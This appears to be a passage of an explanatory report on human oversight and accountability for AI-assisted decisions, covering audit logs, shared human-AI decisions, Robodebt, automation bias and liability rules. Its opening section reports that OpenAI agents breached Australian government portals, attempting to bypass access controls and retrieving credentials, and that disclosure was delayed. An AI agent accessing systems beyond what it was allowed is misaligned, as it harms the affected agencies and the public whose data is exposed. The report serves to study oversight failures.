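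An incident in July affecting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted OpenAI to search its earlier training and evaluation activity for other affected organisations. The search found activity of varying seriousness at four Australian public bodies. At one, attempts to bypass access controls had failed, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The dates are in Australian time:

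| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
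| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

The first delay is the easiest to excuse, because OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI already knew about the breach, and when it did write, it used an address for tip-offs from the public. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

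OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an organisation that relies on someone else's audit has to start from what that audit has found so far.

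The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly noted that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave. It judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review set no reporting rule or start date.

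Government agencies can also be slow to disclose problems. Of the 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to audit findings quoted in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The auditor was independent of the agency. Australia's Auditor-General presented the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025) to parliament and published it, so the agency could not keep the findings private.

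### What an auditor needs

To explain the denial of the kitchen claim, an auditor needs more than the claim form and the denial letter. A useful log would include:

- the claim file as it stood when the system decided;
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the list of exclusions;
- the score and the thresholds that applied at the time;
- the reason the system gave for the denial;
- anything a person looked at, changed or approved.

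Many logs contain much less. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot wrote in November 2026 that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds. At the insurer, such a log might show that the system applied a flood exclusion, but not that the list was a year old. The insurer also has to record the reason for a decision when the system makes it. A reason written only after a complaint may justify the denial but have nothing to do with how the system reached it.

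AI agents need a different kind of record because they take actions as well as make predictions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording those actions. If OpenAI had kept only the question about skin medicines and the model's final answer, its look-back could hardly have found the Medicare breach.

The organisation that must explain a decision may not hold the evidence, because several companies can contribute to it. The insurer has the claim and the list of exclusions, but a supplier may host the model and have replaced it since February. Piernot notes that without records of versions and changes, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed outcome. The insurer would still have to answer to the policyholder, even if it lacked the records to explain why its own system had denied her claim.

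How much an auditor can find out also depends on access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. With black-box access, the auditor can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, documentation, data and the company's own test results. For the kitchen claim, the internal workings would probably matter least, because the fault was in a document the insurer supplied.

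Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for auditing whether AI systems stay reliable as conditions change, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners' comments led to one more, on components that outside suppliers control. Nobody has yet tested the list in real audits. The researchers also warn that evidence can go out of date after deployment, so an audit in spring may be of little use for judging decisions in autumn if the model or the claims have changed.

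Auditors also need some distance from the work they audit. Baum and Laux recommend dividing oversight among people who monitor individual decisions, people who review patterns, and people who check compliance with the rules. An independent person in either of the last two roles can provide critical distance that someone working inside the process may lack. At the insurer, auditors who reported to the head of claims would have a reason to find few errors, since the head of claims would have to explain them.

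### Tutors who audited a chatbot

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) examines what regular auditing is like for the people who do it. The study followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course that gave 159 students an AI learning assistant. As part of their job, the tutors read anonymised chats between students and the assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five chats a week, explaining how the assistant should have behaved. Students and the assistant had 2,493 interactions over the lecture period, far more than the tutors could have followed live.

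The feedback changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before it affected students. In week 9, the researchers turned the most common complaints into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep explanations of context short and make its hints less revealing.

At a workshop halfway through, seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their feedback had any effect. All eight raised the problem at the final workshop, even though the assistant had changed by then. Tutors called the work repetitive, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The insurer's auditors could easily feel the same if they reported 20 errors a week and never heard what came of their reports.

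The tutors also had no common standard for what counted as a mistake. One realised they had seen something as a problem in one chat but taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't settle this, because someone, such as the teaching team, has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that choice. Until then, an error rate would depend partly on which tutor read each chat. The insurer is in a better position because the policy defines many of its errors, though two auditors could still disagree about whether a repair estimate was reasonable.

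From week 9 the tutors could filter conversations, for example by length, and they valued this because it let them focus on the more interesting ones. If the insurer's auditors used a filter to pick only the claims that looked interesting, they could not estimate the error rate among the rest. They could read a random sample first, then use the filter if they had time left.

The study provides more evidence about the experience of auditing than about its results. It covered eight people, who had the new features for only about three weeks, and it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

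### Robodebt and the burden of appealing

The insurer could do without auditors and wait for complaints. Suppose 100 of the week's 500 errors are wrong denials, and one in ten of those policyholders appeals. Their appeals reveal ten errors, and the insurer spends nothing on looking for them. The other 90 policyholders may not know that the denial was wrong, or may lack the time or documents to fight it. Anyone the insurer overpaid has no reason to complain.

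Australia took a similar approach to welfare debts with a scheme known as Robodebt, which was automated but did not use AI. Between 2016 and 2019, the department that later became Services Australia used software to compare the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the software often averaged the annual figure over the year's 26 fortnights.

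Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone with an uneven income. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The software spreads her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She appears to have earned A$13,000 in the second half, when she reported no income, and the department asks her to repay benefits she was entitled to.

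Before Robodebt, staff looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, the department wrote to recipients and left them to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they could not find the payslips, or did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the department could treat the averages as their real income.

Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were normally published, and it kept using averaging for other people. It stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government said it would refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721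 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

The appeals had the opposite weakness to the audits Baum and Laux describe. They reversed individual decisions but left the process as it was, so each person had to win the same argument separately. The insurer could avoid this by requiring a look-back whenever the cause of a successful appeal could have affected other claims. Under this rule, when the policyholder with the flooded kitchen won her appeal, the insurer would have had to find and pay the other 29 people without waiting for them to write.

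## Decisions shared by a person and a machine

In shared decision-making, a person and a machine exchange partial results and build on each other's work, so neither one's output is the decision on its own. The person gets involved before there is anything to approve, whereas in prior review, escalation and audit, the person examines a finished proposal or decision.

At the fictional insurer, the reviewer and the system might work through the claim for the flooded kitchen together. The system reads the file and prompts the reviewer to say whether the water came from outside or from a burst pipe. She sees a muddy line along the wall in the photographs and answers that it came from outside. The system then finds an exclusion for flood damage. She asks when the exclusion took effect and learns that the list of exclusions is a year old. She loads the current one, and the system moves on to the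 repair estimate.

This version ends well only because the reviewer happened to ask about the date. If she hadn't, the insurer would have sent the same wrong denial, based partly on her own answer about the water.

### Whether the person could have judged alone

Baum and Laux call an arrangement complementary if the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement without the system, and hybrid if not.

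One of their examples is a judge who receives a score estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge weighs it alongside the law, the facts of the case and personal impressions. The score may change the sentence, but the judge could have reached the same one without it, so the arrangement is complementary. Their other example is a surgeon whose augmented-reality display adds scans, sensor data and AI-generated tissue classifications to what the surgeon sees. The display shows boundaries and danger zones that would otherwise be invisible, and the surgeon could not have made the same judgement without it.

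The surgeon is a clearer case of shared decision-making than the judge, who receives a finished score and then decides. But a long exchange doesn't make an arrangement hybrid, because the insurer's reviewer could trade twenty messages with the system and still reach a conclusion she could have reached by reading the file.

The test also does not depend on who has the power to act. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can override it. After long use, the clinician may have learned to recognise danger by the system's criteria, and may rely on them even when overriding an alert. Baum and Laux count this as hybrid and warn that it weakens the clinician as an independent check.

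The phrase "in principle" makes the test hard to apply. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) reports that in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing but required them to exercise independent judgement. A sentence that matches the score could come from a judge who exercised that judgement or from one who copied the score. A reviewer with 101 seconds per claim could in principle read the whole policy, but in practice she can't. A fairer test for accountability is whether she could have reached the judgement with the time, documents and skills she actually had.

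The answer affects what a person can reasonably explain. A judge who says only that the score was high has not justified the sentence. A surgeon can explain why she trusted the display and say whether she checked its alignment, but she can't explain why the software classified tissue as healthy.

### Easier to explain, harder to attribute

Chiodo and colleagues argue that a decision process is easier to explain when the person and the machine interact more. Software that presents only a final result is a single large black box. If it asks a person questions along the way, each question reveals something about what it is doing at that point, which divides the process into smaller black boxes.

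The same exchange makes it harder to say who caused the result, because the person's answers change what the machine does next and the machine's questions change how the person sees the case. Chiodo and colleagues therefore call the trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. They doubt that logs would remove it, because a log records what each side contributed but may not show how each contribution affected the result.

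They are right that some questions about shares have no good answer. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly tells the system that a pipe had been leaking for months, and the system applies an exclusion for gradual damage that the insurer has since withdrawn. Correcting either mistake would have saved the claim, so if we credited each with its full effect, the shares would add up to 200%. We could assign 50% to each, but that would be a convention that no log could confirm.

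However, accountability doesn't always require percentages. The log would show both mistakes, so the reviewer could explain how she misread the file, and whoever maintains the list could explain why it was out of date.

In simpler arrangements, too, responsibility is less clear than it seems. Under prior review, the reviewer's signature on the kitchen denial showed who acted last, which is easy to mistake for who caused the harm.

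### Recording both opinions first

An organisation could ask the person to record a view before seeing the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. The doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. One group saw the system's opinion first. The other wrote down their own answers and gave them to the system, which then gave a second opinion and compared the two.

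The second group of doctors had recorded their answers before consulting the system, so the researchers could see what changed. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%) after they consulted it. Without the earlier answers, a hospital would not know that the doctors in those 12 cases had started with better ones.

The record of the machine's part was less reliable. The researchers had told the system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in 48% of a small sample of cases, the system's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the system went first.

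Researchers can run software again without the other party's input, which they can't do with a person. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases, first without and then with a doctor's reasoning. The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the doctor's reasoning included it, and 5.4 points less often when it didn't. That drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

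Rerunning the software can therefore show how much a person's input changed the output, but not always why. If a doctor's list contains the right diagnosis and the model then repeats it, the model may have reasoned better or simply copied the list. Lopez and colleagues could not fully distinguish between these explanations.

The obvious remedy is for the insurer to save the reviewer's view and the system's separate analysis before their exchange begins. This would preserve both initial judgements, though it would not show exactly how the exchange changed the reviewer's mind. Recording works best for arrangements that pass the independence test, and it would not help the surgeon, who has no equivalent judgement to record before the display is switched on.

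Answering first also has drawbacks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Overall scores were similar, at 82% for doctors who answered first and 85% for those who saw the AI system's opinion first. But doctors who answered first scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. If recording a first opinion added 92 seconds to each of the insurer's 10,000 claims, the insurer would need about seven more reviewers.

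A recorded first opinion may protect the person who gave it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that practices would have to weigh this protection against the longer reading time.

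Recording disagreement can also do harm. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), jurors judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that had detected an abnormality. Reviewers who expect the same treatment might stop recording disagreements or change their minds too readily.

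The trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues describe is real, but "unavoidable" is too strong. An organisation can recover much of the attribution if it accepts slower decisions and perhaps lower quality.

### Three rules for assigning responsibility

Under the simplest rule, the human professional answers for everything. Li argues that some tasks need a specific person to bear legal or professional responsibility, even if a machine could do the work. A diagnosis signed by a doctor is a different social act from the same diagnosis produced by an algorithm. He favours designs in which people lead and AI supports them. A patient then knows whom to ask, and the doctor has a strong reason to be careful.

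This is a good argument for having a named person who must explain the decision, but not for making that person take all the blame or pay all the damages. The surgeon chose to rely on the display but could not have checked every classification in it. Chiodo and colleagues object to making the human a "scapegoat" for failures with many causes, and would hold the person wholly liable only for deliberate harm or serious negligence. Even then, they want the designers to answer for missing safeguards.

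Radiologists have been divided over legal responsibility for bad outcomes involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Under the second rule, the parties share responsibility in proportion to their contributions. This seems fairer, but someone has to work out the proportions. Under the third rule, the organisation answers for the person and the machine together. A claimant then does not have to prove which of them caused the error, and the organisation, which designed the arrangement, has a reason to improve it.

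### What the asbestos cases offer

Chiodo and colleagues turn to British cases about mesothelioma, a deadly disease that asbestos can cause, to consider how responsibility could be apportioned. Some workers had breathed asbestos dust at several employers, and doctors could not show whose dust had caused the disease. Under ordinary rules of causation, a worker might have been unable to win against any of them.

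In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that a material increase in the risk was enough for liability. CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* explains that each employer at fault could then be liable for 100% of the damage. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the Lords ruled by four to one that each employer was liable only for its own share, so an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure might pay 30% of the damages.

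Parliament overrode that limit for mesothelioma within the year. The UK Supreme Court later summarised the current rule as making those responsible jointly and severally liable. A victim can collect the full amount from one employer, which can then seek contributions from the others.

The analogy with shared decisions has several weaknesses. The employers had all contributed in the same way, by exposing the worker, so a court could compare how long each exposure lasted. A reviewer's wrong answer and a supplier's faulty software have no common unit. Counting messages or minutes would not help, since one short answer can determine the result.

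The uncertainty is also of a different kind. In the asbestos cases, nobody could discover which exposure had triggered the disease. In the leaking pipe example, we know that both mistakes were necessary, and no further evidence would show how to divide the result between them. Kramer (2006) read Lord Hoffmann's speech in *Barker v Corus* as treating the harm as the creation of a risk, which a court can divide. That approach might suit a dispute between an insurer and its supplier over thousands of claims, where tests could show how much each fault raised the error rate, but it is much less suited to a single denied claim.

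Another difference is that an organisation can often choose how much evidence to keep. The workers could not have recorded which fibre did the damage, but the insurer can save both opinions and every version of its software. A company that kept no records should not be able to use the resulting uncertainty to reduce what it owes.

The word "material" would also cause problems. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that poor training, overwork or extremely biased data could materially increase the risk of harm. Pinsent Masons' *Sienkiewicz v Greif* explains that "material" means more than minimal, and quotes Lord Phillips, who doubted that anyone could define the threshold in numbers. Almost everyone involved in building or running a claims system might meet that threshold.

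The rule that Parliament chose is more useful than the proportions. The policyholder could recover the full amount from the insurer, which could then argue with its supplier about who should bear the cost. This arrangement is close to the third rule and seems the best one for liability. The reviewer would still have to explain her part to the insurer, including what she told the system and why she accepted its replies. Without that internal duty, the third rule could let careless staff avoid answering for their actions because the company is liable.

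The choice of who answers for a decision shared by a person and a machine rests more on argument than on evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers often discussed accountability in teams of people and AI but rarely tested it.

### Whether people and machines decide better together

The case for sharing decisions would be stronger if a person and a machine together usually did better than either one alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores vary), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

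The result depended on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the system alone. The first two rows of the table come from an experiment they discuss, in which the same AI accuracy led to opposite results. The last row gives scores from the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues.

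| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In the diagnosis trial, the gap between the AI system alone and the assisted doctors could be due to chance.

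In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. The analysis is therefore better evidence about advice than about two-way exchange. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, which is too few to show whether this approach works.

Newer evidence is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI. Their October 2026 update covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone and AI alone. The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers had checked only small samples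 of the agents' work.

Medical evidence supports the same conclusion. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compared 8,723 judgements by clinicians across six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI model alone.

Despite these averages, sharing decisions may work when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies from the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers were right. When participants received both explanations from the AI system and feedback on results, the combination tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better of the two, by 0.31. The first figure is uncertain, and none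 of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Still, it is hard to learn when to trust a system without finding out when it was wrong. The insurer's reviewers would rarely find out unless the insurer audited their decisions and told them the results.

The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, the insurer's system might check the invoices while the reviewer judges the photographs. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that clear attribution and good performance may sometimes go together, since it is then obvious whether the person or the system handled each part.

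### Fifty-seven reviewers

If each shared decision took a reviewer 12 minutes, the insurer's 10,000 weekly claims would take 2,000 hours, the work of about 57 reviewers. Its eight reviewers could finish 1,400 claims a week, so the backlog would grow by 8,600 claims a week.

If the insurer hired the other 49 reviewers and sharing prevented 80% of the errors the system would have made alone, 100 wrong decisions would remain each week, compared with 260 under escalation. At €30 an hour, the extra staff would cost about €320 for each additional error prevented. That is less than the €420 cost of a wrong decision in the earlier example, so hiring them could be worthwhile.

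But this still assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one, which the research gives good reason to doubt. If, under both arrangements, they did this to 1% of the correct decisions they handled, the cost per additional error prevented would rise to about €720. Before hiring anyone, the insurer should test its reviewers alone, the system alone and the two together on past claims whose correct outcomes it knows.

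It could also share only the 1,000 claims it already escalates. That would take 200 of its reviewers' 280 hours, leaving enough time to audit about 114 of the 9,000 claims the system decides alone.

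## Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Organisations put a named reviewer on a decision partly because they expect people to check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. For that to happen, the reviewer has to notice that she is answerable, be able to detect the errors, find checking worth her effort, and be able to refuse a proposal safely. Any of these four conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a reviewer at the fictional insurer may care a great deal that her name is on every denial and still approve the denial of the flooded kitchen claim.

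### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulations in the 1990s, which used simple automated aids rather than modern AI. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

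The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Psychologists call missing the events errors of omission and following the contradicted recommendations errors of commission.

The aid was still useful. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They followed the aid even though they underestimated its overall accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were correct 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%.

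In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students had to answer for in a similar simulation. Students who answered for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Answering for something narrower, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. An insurer that questions its reviewers mainly about how many claims they finish should therefore not expect the questioning to make them catch more errors.

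A smaller experiment gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. According to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students made more mistakes when the aid was right 60% of the time rather than 80%, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with airline pilots, but making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The experiment may have found no significant effect because pilots already know they will have to answer for mistakes, so an experimenter's reminder adds little. The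 same may be true of paid reviewers, who already have a manager. The student experiments show that accountability can reduce automation bias over an hour or so, among people who otherwise had nothing at stake.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, distinguishes between process accountability and outcome accountability. Under process accountability, a reviewer explains how she reached her decision, including what she read and which alternatives she considered. Under outcome accountability, she answers for whether the decision turned out to be right.

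Lerner and Tetlock concluded that process accountability tends to make people weigh the evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability can make them defend choices they have already made. They also found that accountability encourages careful thought only when people know about it before they decide. People must also expect a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. When they know the audience's opinion, they often adopt it. For example, reviewers can tell which answer their team leader would like if she complains every morning about the length of the queue.

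Outcome accountability has done better where people learn how their decisions turned out. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time.

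The insurer's reviewers rarely learn which of their approvals were wrong, so for a single claim it makes more sense to hold them accountable for how they reviewed it. This is also fairer in the flooded kitchen case, where a careful reviewer could have followed every instruction and still approved the denial. But a process standard can become a formality. If the insurer only checks that reviewers opened the policy, some will open it without reading it. Once auditors have measured how many errors each reviewer catches over several months, the insurer could hold reviewers accountable for that too.

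### When accepting is the rational choice

A reviewer who knows her duty and could do it may still decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this as a choice between accepting an AI system's answer and working out one's own. Suppose the system is right with probability *P*<sub>AI</sub> and the person with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>. A correct decision earns the person a reward *γ*, a wrong one costs a penalty *β*, and working out the answer takes effort worth *λ*. A rational person then accepts the system's answer whenever

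*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

The last term is how much less accurate than the reviewer the system can be before checking is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer would get 92% of a certain kind of claim right and the system gets 85% right. If checking costs her €1 of effort, and the reward and penalty total €10, the term is 10 percentage points. The system is only 7 points less accurate, so she accepts its answer, even though she knows her own would be more likely to be right. If the reward and penalty totalled €20, the term would fall to 5 points and she would check.

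In this model, accountability works by raising the reward or the penalty, but a penalty matters only if someone discovers the mistake. If one in 50 wrong approvals is discovered, a €100 penalty has an expected cost of €2 per wrong approval.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI system's answer or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had worked it out themselves. A third group earned the same 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus for their own correct answers when the system had low confidence.

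| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the system was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the system's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the system | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the system's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the system's answer. Overall accuracy changed by about one point in either direction, too little to establish with much confidence in groups of 60. The last row partly reflects honest agreement, but some participants admitted that they had pretended to work out an answer so they could collect the bonus. An insurer that rewarded reviewers for "independent" decisions could expect some of them to pretend too.

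Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that performance bonuses had no consistent effect on 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The effort required had a clearer effect, as workers accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right one for each error they flagged. Attitudes to AI mattered even more, with sceptical workers catching errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

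Both experiments used brief tasks and small payments. A paid reviewer has more at stake because she could lose her job over a bad decision, but a full queue also leaves her less time to check each claim.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

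Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The other 474 had a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers explained the difference and warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into discrimination against women. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. When a system rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The aversion did not prevent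 discrimination, because people who often ignored the advice still shifted towards it.

The payments may help explain why the warning had so little effect. Most participants would have earned more by following every recommendation, from either system, than they did from their own choices. Rejecting a discriminatory recommendation could therefore cost them money. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer, and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the system.

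The experiment did not vary accountability, so it can't show whether requiring reviewers to explain each choice would have reduced the discrimination. But it shows why it matters who a reviewer answers to. A recruiter who answers to a sales director for how well new staff perform has a different reason to be careful than one who answers to an equality regulator.

The mock jurors' harsher view of radiologists who disagreed with an AI system suggests that refusing can be risky in other ways. At the insurer, a reviewer who wrongly overturns a denial also costs the company money straight away.

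### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the fullest argument against relying on reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it.

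Restricting solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. Under policies that call for meaningful oversight, reviewers are usually supposed to understand the system and consider all the evidence. But explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training.

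These findings stem from a problem with the task itself. A government agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green considers spotting them harder than making the prediction oneself.

That is convincing for predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can look up the answer, but less so for errors that a reviewer can check against a document. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI system's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. Finding out whether a policy covers flood damage is that kind of check, if the reviewer has the policy in front of her. Green also reports an exception to his own argument, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's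 errors.

His second objection is that a reviewer's presence gives a false sense of security, so agencies adopt algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The agency would then have to publish this case and get democratic approval before using the system. An insurer could run the experiment, although it has no electorate to approve the system.

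Newer studies mostly support Green on detection. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it had got wrong, where human judgement was most needed. On those questions, people adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

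In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. When the bias was severe, people chose the system's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. This is much higher than the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. One likely reason is that the candidates in *No Thoughts Just AI* were equally qualified, so people had little else to base their choice on. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and they had preferences about all three.

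The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. This qualifies Green's conclusion more than it contradicts it. If these conditions matter, an organisation can try to improve them, but it can't assume that a reviewer will catch errors just because a policy requires human review.

### Deciding before seeing the proposal

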